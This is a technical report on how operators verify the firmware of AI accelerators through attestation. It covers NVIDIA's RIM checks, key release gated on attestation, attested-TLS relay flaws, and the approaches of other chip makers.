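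If an operator signs its own drivers, every driver it has ever signed with that certificate will still load, including those with known flaws. The operator can limit this by periodically changing the certificate and removing the old one from its images. It should also keep the signing key off the servers, where an intruder could use it to sign an altered driver.

An approved VBIOS and driver can still run with the wrong settings. The Linux kernel documentation explains that such settings have an active value, which applies until the next start, and a persistent value, stored in the GPU board's InfoROM memory, which applies afterwards. CC mode and memory error correction both work this way, so a GPU could have CC mode on today and restart with it off. A fleet inventory should record both values and treat any difference as a pending change that someone must explain.

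### New, repaired and returned machines

A new server may arrive with firmware that is months old, so the operator should install an approved set of versions before the server joins the fleet. Delivery is also the best time to record each GPU's identity. NVIDIA's attestation claims include the hardware model and a unique identifier, which the operator can compare with the order and keep for later checks. If a different identifier later appears in the same slot, somebody has replaced the GPU.

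Repairing a GPU can change its measurements. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently turn off faulty channels in their high-bandwidth memory by burning fuses. NVIDIA warns that GPUs repaired this way may fail attestation with certain drivers from the 550 branch, because the RIMs for those drivers don't account for the changed fuses. Driver 550.127.05 and later versions handle the repair correctly.

An operator that had pinned one of the earlier drivers might then see a repaired GPU fail the check for a harmless reason. Staff could also use the advisory to dismiss a real problem, so they should accept this explanation only if repair records show that the GPU had the procedure. Updating the driver and checking again gives better evidence, since the mismatch should disappear if the repair caused it.

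The check between tenants has to be stricter, particularly after a customer has rented a whole server with administrator rights. That customer could have installed an older signed VBIOS or changed the stored settings, and reinstalling the operating system would not undo either change. Before the next customer arrives, the provider should restore the approved firmware, including the BMC's, and reset the stored settings, then restart the server and run attestation with a new nonce.

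If the measurements don't match, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If that fails too, the user should stop using the GPU and report it to the machine's owner. The owner is often a provider, which therefore needs a place to put failed machines and someone to investigate them.

### Attestation with CC mode off

Many AI servers run without confidential computing (CC), but their operators still want proof of which firmware their GPUs run. NVIDIA designed and tested a software library called Corelib for Blackwell GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the library, Corelib collects attestation evidence from a GPU with CC mode off by communicating directly with its firmware over SPDM. The request goes through the host, so an intruder there could block it but couldn't forge the answer.

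It is less clear whether Hopper GPUs can be attested without CC mode. NVIDIA's attestation toolkit supports "general GPU attestation" without CC mode and can collect evidence through either Corelib or NVML, the GPU management library. The toolkit's instructions don't list which GPU generations support collection through NVML. NVIDIA's own fleet service doesn't attest Hopper GPUs at all, so operators should test this on their own machines before relying on it.

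An operator might prefer to request evidence through the BMC, which would work even if the host's operating system were compromised or switched off. Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, has a command for requesting signed SPDM measurements. NVIDIA demonstrates it with a network card and documents the same method for NVLink switch trays, but neither example covers the GPU itself. The external security chip on some GPU boards can report without the host's help, but its reports don't cover the GSP firmware.

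NVIDIA's main tool for whole fleets is Fleet Intelligence, a free online service. NVIDIA says it supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. An agent on each server sends data on temperature, power, errors and configuration to NVIDIA, and operators can check whether drivers, firmware and BIOS settings are consistent across their machines. The agent, whose source code is public, can't change the host's configuration.

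The service also sends attestation evidence to NRAS, daily or on demand, and shows whether each GPU passed. This works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs with CC mode off. Hopper GPUs appear in the inventory without an attestation result, and GPUs in CC mode need a separate check from inside the CVM.

A match with a RIM indicates that the parts the GPU measures haven't been tampered with. It doesn't show that they are current, because an old release can match its own RIM. NVIDIA therefore goes too far when it says these checks ensure that every GPU has a known-good configuration that is "untampered with and up to date". The operator still has to compare the reported versions with its list. The agent only reads data, so another system has to keep work away from a GPU that fails.

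### Withdrawn manifests and offline sites

Because RIM certificates expire, every pinned version has a time limit. In the sample claims from NVIDIA's configuration guide, the certificate for the NVSwitch firmware's RIM expired in May 2026. NVIDIA tells users in its troubleshooting guide to move to a newer version when a RIM's certificate has expired, so operators can't count on a renewal. They should record the earliest expiry date for each approved set and have a replacement ready before then.

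Revocation comes with less warning. If NVIDIA withdraws the RIM for a pinned driver, every GPU with that driver may fail its next check. This is a good reason to keep two tested sets in service, preferably on different driver branches.

An operator can reduce this effect by caching NVIDIA's revocation responses. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes a cache whose lifetime the operator sets. However, the toolkit normally puts a new nonce in each request, which a cached response can't contain. NVIDIA's *Evidence Policy* allows operators to turn off the nonce check for this purpose, but warns that an attacker could then replay an old response, and recommends an encrypted connection as a partial defense. The same settings can make the toolkit accept RIMs that NVIDIA has placed on hold, an option that a production fleet should leave off.

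A withdrawn version can keep passing until the cache expires. In a sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the next update is due after exactly one day, which is a sensible upper limit for a connected site. RIM files are easier to store because NVIDIA says it doesn't change them after publication. According to the IETF page on NVIDIA's RIM service, the service sends no instructions about how long to keep them. NVIDIA's *Attestation SDK C++* includes an option to read them from a local folder.

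Staff at a site with no internet connection have to carry both kinds of data in by hand or use Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's on-premises system. If they refresh the data weekly, a RIM that NVIDIA revokes just after a refresh could keep passing for almost seven days. Staff can close this gap by deleting the affected version from the operator's own list the same day they read a bulletin about it.

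## How can the check be tied to each workload?

An operator can tie attestation to a workload by withholding something the workload needs, usually the key that decrypts the model's weights, until the machine has passed. The operator then has to know that the key went to the machine that passed. It also has to know how long it can rely on a pass, because an attestation report describes a GPU at one moment and a training job may run on that GPU for weeks.

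### From the nonce to the reset

Suppose a company keeps encrypted weights in a cloud and the decryption key in its own key service. A CVM and its GPU start at 06:00, and the company's job arrives three hours later.

| Time | Event | What the company learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The key service sends a nonce | Any report with this nonce is newer than the request | Whether the machine is acceptable |
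| 09:00:02 | The CVM and the GPU return signed reports | Both signed after the nonce arrived | Whether the measurements match |
| 09:00:05 | The verifiers accept both reports | The machine has approved code and settings | Whether that code has undiscovered flaws |
| 09:00:06 | The CVM sets the GPU to READY | The GPU can accept work | Which work it will get |
| 09:00:07 | The key service releases the key | A machine that passed can decrypt the weights | What the CVM will do with them |
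| 09:10:00 | The job starts | Nothing new, because nobody has checked again | Whether an intruder has got in since 09:00:02 |
| 13:00:00 | A fault resets the GPU | The old report no longer describes the GPU | Which firmware it will load next |

The report is almost ten minutes old when the job starts and almost four hours old at the reset. The GPU's design prevents some changes during that time. Its loaded firmware can't change until a reset, and the host can't swap in another GPU undetected because the driver shares session keys with the original one. The reset wipes those keys and the GPU's memory, which stops the job. The company should then send a new nonce and repeat the whole check before releasing the key again.

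Tying the check to each workload doesn't help if an intruder exploits a flaw in firmware or a driver that is already running. The start-up measurements would stay the same, so even a new report might look normal.

The nonce also needs a time limit. Without one, the host could hold back a signed report for hours and deliver it after the machine had changed. If the key service rejects replies that arrive more than 60 seconds after it issues the nonce, no report it accepts can be more than 60 seconds old. Intel warns that the nonce from its own attestation service can expire before NVIDIA's online verifier, NRAS, responds, and advises customers to have their software retry.

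### The full gate

A complete check before a confidential workload has five steps:

1. The CPU signs a report on the CVM's code, and a verifier checks it.
2. Software inside the CVM collects the GPU's report and sends it to a verifier.
3. If the GPU passes, the CVM sets it to READY.
4. The key service confirms that both results are good, then encrypts the weights key so that only this CVM can read it.
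5. The CVM decrypts the weights in its protected memory and sends them to the GPU over their encrypted session.

The third step isn't automatic. NVIDIA says that a GPU in CC mode doesn't become ready just by passing attestation, so the user or the system that manages the machine has to give a separate command. An administrator inside the CVM can give this command, and nothing in NVIDIA's description suggests that the GPU checks the attestation result first. The READY setting therefore helps prevent mistakes, but the company can't rely on it if an intruder controls the CVM. In that case, the company's protection comes from the key service, which runs outside the CVM and can refuse to release keys.

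For the fourth step, the CVM can generate a key pair and put a hash of the public key in Report Data, a field in its CPU report whose contents the CVM chooses. The key service encrypts the weights key with that public key, so a host administrator who intercepts the reply can't read it without the CVM's private key.

NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers follows the same principle. Its key broker service releases model keys only after the hardware's evidence has been checked.

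### Combining the CPU's and the GPU's results

Intel Trust Authority can check a CVM and its GPUs together, which Intel calls composite attestation. First, a program in the CVM collects one report from the CPU and another from the GPU's driver. The key service eventually receives a single token with both results and can apply one policy to it. Intel prefers this to attesting the GPU alone because a GPU depends on the CVM to manage its data and can't protect a confidential workload by itself.

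The two reports don't automatically prove that the GPU belongs to the CVM. In Intel's sample token, the GPU's claims include its identifier, its versions and the nonce, but nothing that identifies the CVM. Using the same nonce for both reports would show that both were made for the same request, but not that the GPU and the CVM were connected. Intel's documentation says the server with the GPU can be "local or remote".

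The CVM's software has to supply the link. A genuine driver requests the report from the GPU it shares session keys with. If the CPU's report covers that driver and the program that collects the evidence, the key service can reasonably conclude that the GPU's report came from the attached GPU. An intruder who altered either program could fetch a passing report from a healthy GPU elsewhere.

The CVM can tie the two reports together more closely by computing its Report Data as

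*report data* = H(*nonce* ‖ *CVM's public key* ‖ *GPU report*)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the values end to end. A host administrator then can't combine one CVM's report with another CVM's GPU report. Dishonest software in the CVM could still hash any GPU report it liked, so the company has to pin the CVM's software as strictly as the GPU's firmware.

### The missing link to cloud key services

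Many companies keep their keys in a cloud provider's key management service, which may not support GPU attestation. In issue 135 of NVIDIA's nvtrust repository, *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, a user says that the key services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can't use the claims in an NRAS token as conditions for releasing a key. Amazon's service can already release keys based on attestation from Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's own isolated environments.

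Customers can use a broker, a small program that checks the NRAS token and then asks the key service for the key. They can also configure HashiCorp Vault, a separate product for storing secrets, to accept tokens signed with NVIDIA's keys. A broker is another program that an attacker could target, and it can obtain the keys to every model it serves.

The user suggests that NVIDIA make this easier by publishing a small, standard discovery file, which Amazon's login system needs before it will accept NRAS tokens as credentials. NVIDIA already publishes the keys for checking these tokens, but not this file. Publishing it might be only a partial solution, because the key service would still need a rule about the token's contents, such as whether the measurements matched. The user separately asks for such rules and acknowledges that they probably require cooperation between NVIDIA and the cloud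 providers.

The user also wants the GPU to generate its own key pair and include the public key in its attestation report, so that a key service could encrypt the weights key directly for the GPU. The user's servers have GPUs in CC mode but no CVM, so the decrypted weights briefly appear in ordinary host memory. A CVM already solves that problem, though the user objects that CPU protection breaks common monitoring and management tools. The request comes from one person who admits to being fairly new to GPUs, and it doesn't cover what every cloud offers.

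### Eight GPUs and four switches

A large model often needs all eight GPUs in a server. The GPUs exchange data through separate switch chips over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On H100 and H200 servers, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs and four switches to one CVM.

Protected PCIe mode encrypts traffic between the CVM and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. As a result, someone who tapped the connections between GPUs could read that traffic, and so could malicious firmware in a switch. Other software on the host shouldn't be able to use the switches, because they belong to the CVM.

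The switches therefore must also pass attestation, bringing the total to 12 devices. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust a Go Library for NVIDIA GPU and NVSwitch Confidential Computing* announces a library that collects evidence from GPUs and switches and sends it to NRAS for checking.

Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request. Customers have to rewrite any policy made for the older single-GPU format, because each GPU's claims are now in a different place. Intel describes these requests as containing only GPUs, so a customer using Protected PCIe may need to get the switches' results separately.

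The policy should also require eight different GPU identifiers and four different switch identifiers. Otherwise, a compromised CVM could submit one healthy GPU's report eight times. Even if 12 different devices pass, that doesn't prove they are connected to each other, so the CVM's software has to check the connections too.

### Whole racks

NVIDIA's largest systems connect GPUs across an entire rack. Each rack has compute trays, which hold the CPUs, GPUs and network devices, and switch trays, which connect the GPUs. A model's data can cross several trays, so attesting one server no longer covers the data's whole path.

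Support for confidential computing is less clear at this scale. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes listed support for at most eight Hopper GPUs or one B200 per CVM. The CVM and the B200 exchange encrypted data through a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that both can access.

In January 2026 NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs, as its first rack-scale system with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. This implies that its earlier Blackwell racks didn't protect the whole rack in this way. Support for Rubin was apparently still to come in May, when Red Hat (2026) described confidential computing as available on Hopper and Blackwell "today, and Rubin in the future".

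A customer who rents a whole rack should ask which connections the rack encrypts and whether its switch trays supply attestation evidence. Collecting the results is harder at that scale. Intel allows at most eight GPUs per request, so a 72-GPU rack would need nine requests, and the customer would have to confirm that all nine tokens belonged to the same job.

### When the evidence and the connection don't match

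Someone who sends private questions to a model needs to know that their connection ends inside the attested CVM. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, normally uses a certificate to show who runs the server. Attested TLS sends evidence about the server's hardware and software, either alongside the certificate or in its place. In 2026 researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that, with common designs, a client could accept genuine evidence and still connect to the wrong machine.

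*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. One is a diversion attack, in which the client reaches a different server from the one it wanted. The paper reports that Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft were vulnerable to this because both replace the usual certificate with attestation evidence. The client can tell that a server runs the right software, but not whose server it is. An attacker could therefore send the client to a machine in the attacker's own building.

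In a relay attack, the attacker obtains evidence from a genuine machine and presents it as their own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined seven ways to link evidence to a connection during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. None of them prevented a relay attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) conflates the two attacks, but the seven designs were tested against relay attacks.

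| What the evidence includes | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | An earlier design for Meta's AI system |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | |
| An "early exporter", a value derived from the client's first message | |
| The server's public key | |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | |
| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project and Meta's updated design |
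| The attestation nonce, the public key and the early exporter | An IETF draft |

The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They asked whether the following rule always held for a piece of evidence *E*:

client accepts *E* with key *x*, and server produces *E* with key *y* ⇒ *x* = *y*

If the keys can differ, an attacker can sit between two separate connections and pass the evidence from one to the other. The researchers tested the rule at three levels: the shared secret from the Diffie–Hellman exchange, the key that protects the client's handshake messages, and the key that protects the client's data afterwards. The third is the strongest, because if the rule holds there, it also holds at the other two.

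A design that sends its evidence during the handshake can reach at most the second level. It can't reach the third because the key for the client's data depends on the handshake up to the server's final message, and the server has to send the evidence before that message. Sardar and colleagues consider the second level insufficient because the client hasn't yet authenticated the server when the handshake key is created.

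### How serious the flaw is

If the evidence contains only a nonce from the client, an attacker can forward that nonce to a genuine machine and return its answer. If the evidence also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key too.

CVE-2026-33697 is a case of the second kind, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel processors. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS key through physical access or certain attacks that leak secrets from a processor. The attacker could then impersonate the attested service and receive data the client meant for it. No patch was available when the entry appeared in March 2026, more than five months after the researchers first reported the flaw.

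Researchers disagree about how likely such a leak is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) assumes that it would require a physical attack. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists other routes, including software bugs and weak random numbers. It cites a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could supply poor random numbers while reporting success. The paper doesn't say that this flaw exposed the key of any attested TLS product, but the flaw shows that a leak doesn't always require a physical attack.

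The evidence in these attacks is genuine, but the client wrongly concludes that it describes the other end of the connection. Even a perfect check of eight GPUs wouldn't help a client whose requests were going to a different GPU elsewhere. The results don't show that a GPU or CPU attestation report can be forged.

### Repairs

Sardar and colleagues recommend requesting evidence after the handshake, when the keys for the client's data exist. Cocos AI's repair, in version 0.9.0, does this. As Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain, the old evidence contained

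H(*server's public key* ‖ *nonce*)

and the new evidence contains

H(*server's public key* ‖ *Exporter*(*label*, *nonce*))

The exporter is a TLS function that derives a value from the connection's secrets. An attacker with a stolen private key would have one connection to the client and another to the genuine server. The two connections would give different exporter values, so the client would reject the relayed evidence.

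Oina and Miladinovic describe this as second-level protection, which Sardar and colleagues consider too weak. The repair may be stronger than that label implies. In TLS 1.3, the ordinary exporter and the keys for the client's data both depend on the handshake up to the server's final message.

Even a sound formula works only if the verifier is correct. In August 2026 Cocos AI published two more advisories, both with a severity score of 9.1. One concerned a verifier that could accept evidence from AMD processors even when the Report Data was empty or missing.

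Other developers responded too. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its vulnerable project in July, and one IETF draft was withdrawn the next day. Privasys, which makes software for confidential computing, moved two of its projects to post-handshake attestation in September. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) lists Privasys's enclave-os-virtual system as vulnerable before versions tdx-v0.2.43 and tdx-gpu-v0.6.27, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) lists Privasys's client software as vulnerable before version 0.5.0.

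In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still counted Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, as vulnerable. Contrast's status seems to have changed later that month, because OffSeq's entry on CVE-2026-100835 (2026), which describes a relay flaw in the product, covers only versions before 1.16.0.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues for attesting each machine before any connection exists and giving it a shared secret only if it passes. The machines then use that secret to authenticate their connections. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a product based on this approach. The approach resembles releasing a weights key and has a similar weakness, since the secret has to reach the right CVM. If its delivery relies on a leaked private key, the attacker gets the secret too.

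Two further proposals address which machine responds. *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to an expected organization, to counter diversion. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the server's public Diffie–Hellman value for the current connection into the evidence, without changing the application. Its software attests that value only if it belongs to an active connection on the same machine. Sardar and colleagues would probably still object, because they believe the evidence must include a secret shared by the client and server.

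Linking evidence to every connection can add a lot of overhead. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* reports that its developers adopted this approach for its security and later found it a poor fit for large systems. The alternative is to link the evidence to a longer-lasting identity that many connections can use, but a stolen identity key then does more damage.

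### Checking again during a long job

No standard interval exists for repeating attestation during a training run. The GPU's firmware can't change without a reset, so checking every few seconds would mostly produce the same measurements. Repeating attestation is most important before the job resumes after a reset, driver reload, repair or server replacement.

Regular checks are still useful because the expected answer can change. NVIDIA may revoke a certificate, or the operator may remove a flawed version from its list. With daily checks, a revocation could go unnoticed for almost 24 hours.

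At one request per server, a 60-day run on 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers would take 7,680 attestation requests with daily checks and 184,320 with hourly ones. If one request in 10,000 failed because of a network fault, the operator would expect about one false alarm with daily checks and 18 with hourly ones. Stopping the whole run each time would be wasteful, so the operator should retry with a new nonce and pause the job only if the failure continues. A daily check, with an extra one after each reset or security bulletin, seems a reasonable starting point.

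Encryption can also force a restart. On its *nvTrust* page for early H100 software, NVIDIA told users to restart the virtual machine when the machine's single session key reached the encryption standard's limit. The August 2025 release for the B200 still couldn't replace a session key during a job. Where such a limit applies, the operator can schedule the restart for just after the job saves a checkpoint (a copy of its progress) and repeat the full attestation then.

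Repeated checks are easier when the client can request evidence after the handshake, because it can request new evidence over the same connection. If evidence is sent only during the handshake, the client has to reconnect for each check.

A failed check doesn't take back a key that the machine already has, or remove decrypted weights from its memory. The operator can limit the damage by releasing what the job needs in stages. For example, it could encrypt each day's training data with a different key and release each key only after the server passes a new check. A server that failed would keep what it already had but couldn't decrypt any more data.

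## How do accelerators other than NVIDIA's prove their state?

The other large makers of AI accelerators give customers less to check than NVIDIA does. An NVIDIA customer can get a signed report from the GPU and compare it with published values. AMD's public account of security on its Instinct GPUs doesn't mention such a report. Google has mostly checked its TPUs internally, and AWS signs a report about the rented machine rather than about its Trainium chip. Intel's Gaudi driver can request a report from the chip, but it isn't clear how a customer would check that report.

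### AMD Instinct

In AMD's *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), security architect Nathan Nadarajah says that GPU security starts with secure boot from power-on, and names a root of trust in the silicon as a key technology. He doesn't describe the individual checks or say whether customers can obtain measurements. He also says that AMD's Instinct data center GPUs are "advancing GPU confidential computing capabilities", which sounds more like work in progress than a finished product.

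Customers would have good reason to want the firmware version from the chip itself. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6008, February 2025* (2025) covers two medium-severity flaws that affect a server with MI300X GPUs. One is in the AMD Secure Processor, which handles security functions on AMD's chips. An attacker who already had high privileges could use that flaw to write to memory outside their control, and might then read confidential data.

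AMD does document attestation for another product, the Alveo MA35D, a video-processing card from Xilinx, which AMD bought in 2022. Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation* describes how the card's controller returns firmware measurements over SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's GPUs also use. The controller supports five SPDM commands, but not the standard one for fetching a certificate chain, so a verifier would need some other way to find out whose key had signed the measurements.

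AMD has released newer chips since Nadarajah spoke in March 2025, including the next Instinct generation, which launched in July 2026 (Killian, 2026, *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More*). A buyer should ask AMD whether those GPUs return a signed report, and where to find the expected measurements.

### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and long ran them only in its own data centers. The fullest public account of how Google checks them covers Private AI Compute, a service that uses Gemini models to process requests from users' phones. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company extended its security hardware to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation.

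The root of trust is Titan, a Google security chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Titan sits between a machine's boot flash and the processors that start from it, including the CPU and the BMC. Titan can block firmware that Google has withdrawn, which prevents deliberate rollback and accidental reinstallation.

A TPU server in Private AI Compute has to pass attestation before it can receive users' data:

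1. The server produces evidence about its software, from the first code that Google can change up to the operating system. Keys that the factory tied to Titan vouch for this evidence.
2. Google compares the evidence with reference values that it keeps internally.
3. If they match, Google gives the server a secret key.
4. Other servers connect only to a machine that can prove it has valid credentials.

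Google also uses Titan to protect its machines' credentials more generally. According to Google Cloud, Titan "seals" a credential by encrypting it and attaching a policy that the machine must satisfy before Titan will decrypt it. This has much the same effect as withholding a model's key until a GPU passes attestation, except that a chip in the machine controls access instead of a remote key service.

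Users can't examine the TPU evidence. Google called this attestation "internal-facing" in November 2025 and said it planned to let outside experts inspect the evidence. Google does publish hashes of the service's application programs before they handle traffic. Outsiders can use these hashes to notice an unexpected release, but not to learn what a program does.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They identify Borg Prime, which coordinates tasks across Google's network, as the system that verifies attestation evidence. They found strong protection against a single malicious employee, but concluded that Google as a whole could still expose users' data, for example by having Borg Prime approve an altered server. The architecture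 review, which took 21 of the 100 person-days, included the TPU platform, but most of the detailed work concerned the servers and connections in front of it.

Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power unavoidable because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden channel for extracting data. The theoretical alternative, computing on data that stays encrypted, is still far too slow for AI models.

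This argument is correct about the chip's maker, and it applies to NVIDIA too. But it doesn't follow that the same company must also run the machines and check the evidence. If a customer rents an NVIDIA GPU from Google, Google can't forge the GPU's report without a key that only the GPU holds. With a TPU, Google makes the chip, runs it and decides whether its evidence passes.

Google Cloud quotes a customer, Vertebrae, that chose virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs because it needed hardware-signed attestation of both the CPU and the GPU.

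Google may be about to offer something similar for TPUs. In November 2026 it announced the TPU 8tx, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes as "optimized for secure and confidential inference" and lists as coming soon. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx has the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip, but is paired with an AMD EPYC CPU instead of Google's Arm-based one. Google probably chose the AMD CPU because it supports CVMs, which Private AI Compute already uses for its other servers. It isn't yet clear whether customers will receive a signed report from the TPU.

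The question is becoming more pressing because Google now lets customers install TPUs in their own data centers (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Those customers control the building and perhaps the host, but they would learn nothing about the chip from an attestation system that works only inside Google's network.

### AWS Trainium

Annapurna Labs designs Trainium, Amazon's AI training chip, and makes the hardware for Nitro, the system of separate cards and a small hypervisor that AWS uses to run its virtual machines. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, AWS updates the critical firmware on Nitro cards with signed packages. This doesn't establish what checks the firmware on Trainium itself.

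For years, AWS mainly offered customers a promise about access. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying that Nitro gives no Amazon employee any way to reach the data that customers send to an accelerator. The promise covers Trainium, its sister chip Inferentia and GPUs, but customers could not verify it themselves.

In September 2025, AWS introduced attestation for its virtual machines, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). A customer first builds a special machine image and calculates its reference measurements, as *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* explains. A virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component for storing measurements, records what the machine loads when it starts. The Nitro hypervisor then signs a report of these measurements.

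A TPM keeps measurements in registers called PCRs. Software can't write a chosen value into one. It can only add a measurement, which replaces the register's value with a hash of the old value joined to the measurement:

*new value* = H(*old value* ‖ *measurement*)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order, and malicious code that starts late can't erase the record of what came before it.

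AWS makes an exception for its own early boot code. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers that usually measure this code always contain constant values, so that AWS can update it safely. These updates therefore don't make customers' machines fail attestation, but customers can't see when the code changes. NVIDIA publishes new expected values for each firmware release, so its customers can see changes but have more work to do.

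AWS says customers can use its report to prove which drivers a machine is running. NVIDIA's GPU report leaves out the kernel driver, which the GPU doesn't measure. But the hypervisor signs AWS's report, not the Trainium chip, so the report gives no direct evidence about the chip's firmware.

### Intel Gaudi and the comparison

The open-source Linux driver for Gaudi, Intel's line of AI accelerators, defines a request for an attestation report of the chip's boot. The caller supplies a nonce and gets back a set of measurements, a signature and a certificate for the signing key. Gaudi's approach therefore appears closer to NVIDIA's than Trainium's does. But to check the report, a customer would also need a trusted root certificate and a list of expected measurements, and the driver supplies neither. The driver also doesn't show whether every Gaudi model supports the request, or whether a cloud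 provider would let customers use it.

| Accelerator | What verifies the firmware | Signed report from the accelerator for the customer? | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | The Foundation Security Processor, on some boards with an external chip | Yes | The customer, using NVIDIA's certificates and expected values |
| AMD Instinct | A root of trust in the silicon | Not established | Not established |
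| Google TPU | A root of trust based on Titan | Not in Private AI Compute; not established for TPU 8tx | Google |
| AWS Trainium | Not established | Not established; the Nitro hypervisor signs a report on the virtual machine | The customer can check the virtual machine's software, but not AWS's early boot code |
| Intel Gaudi | Not established | The Linux driver can request one | Not established |

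"Not established" doesn't mean that the maker lacks the feature. AMD, for instance, may give large customers documents that it doesn't publish.

### Mali, where nothing checked the firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers, show why a chip needs something to verify its firmware. A microcontroller inside the GPU schedules work and manages memory. The host's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file, and according to *FAARM*, nothing checks a signature on it.

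In 2025 Lu and colleagues demonstrated MOLE, an attack on this gap. Earlier systems such as StrongBox and CAGE aimed to protect data on Arm GPUs even if an attacker controlled the operating system's kernel. They used TrustZone, Arm's hardware separation between secure and ordinary software, to keep the kernel out of GPU memory, but they trusted the microcontroller, which could still reach that memory.

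MOLE replaced the microcontroller's firmware with a malicious version. The attackers could then copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second, fast enough to steal a 4 GB model in 100 seconds. They could also change an AI model's results with almost no effect on the GPU's speed.

MOLE requires kernel privileges, which usually let an attacker read GPU data anyway on a device without GPU memory protection. The attack therefore matters mostly on systems designed to keep GPU data secret from the kernel, where it completely defeats that protection.

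*FAARM* proposes a signature check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor:

1. The driver hands over the firmware, a manifest with its version number, and the maker's signature.
2. The monitor hashes the firmware and checks the signature on the hash and manifest with a public key stored on the device.
3. It rejects the firmware unless the version is newer than the last one it accepted.
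4. It writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that region.
5. It records the new version number.

In tests, hashing and checking the signature took an average of 1.34 milliseconds and locking took another 0.22. The total is less than 2% of the 100 milliseconds or more that a GPU typically needs to start. The system rejected every altered or outdated image in 50 attempts with each kind.

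However, these results come from tests in Google Colab, an online programming service, where ordinary programs simulated the driver and the secure monitor. They show that the checking logic works, but not that a real Mali GPU would enforce the lock or take the same time. The paper acknowledges that the design needs testing on hardware and that a flaw in the secure monitor would defeat it. Without a hardware lock, an attacker might also be able to tamper with the firmware briefly during a power cycle.

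The published steps also contain an apparent mistake. The monitor accepts only versions newer than the last one, but the driver has to load the firmware again at every start, so a device that accepted version 5 would reject it after a restart. Accepting equal or newer versions would fix this.

Despite its name, FAARM doesn't offer attestation to anyone outside the device. It leaves that for future work, so for now the proposal is a form of secure boot.

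### Open building blocks

Several industry projects could save each maker from designing its own system. The best known is Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares data center designs.

Caliptra measures a chip's code and settings and signs the results with a key unique to that chip. Google Cloud says it is meant for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, but doesn't name the TPU generations that contain it. An attacker with access to a circuit board can tamper with the wires between a processor and an external security chip, so that the security chip doesn't detect a change in the firmware. This is much harder with Caliptra because it is in the same piece of silicon as the processor. Google still uses Titan because Caliptra mainly measures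 code, while Titan controls which code a machine may load.

Anyone can inspect Caliptra's design, which isn't true of the firmware on NVIDIA's security processors. But customers can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches the published design, and a flaw in a shared design could affect chips from several makers.

OCP also has a specification for attestation. Slides from a talk at Future of Memory and Storage (2025), a storage industry conference, show how a device can follow it by combining secure boot and fuse-based rollback protection with measurements reported over SPDM. If all makers did this, an operator could collect evidence from several brands of accelerator in the same way. Each maker would still have to publish its expected measurements.

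A separate OCP program, S.A.F.E., arranges independent reviews of firmware. AMD says it uses the program's reviewers for its hardware and firmware. The reviewers' published summaries include a hash of the firmware they examined, which an operator could compare with the hash a device reports. That would help with a weakness in NVIDIA's system, where NVIDIA supplies both the firmware and the measurements expected of it. But each review covers only one firmware version, and reviewers may miss flaws.

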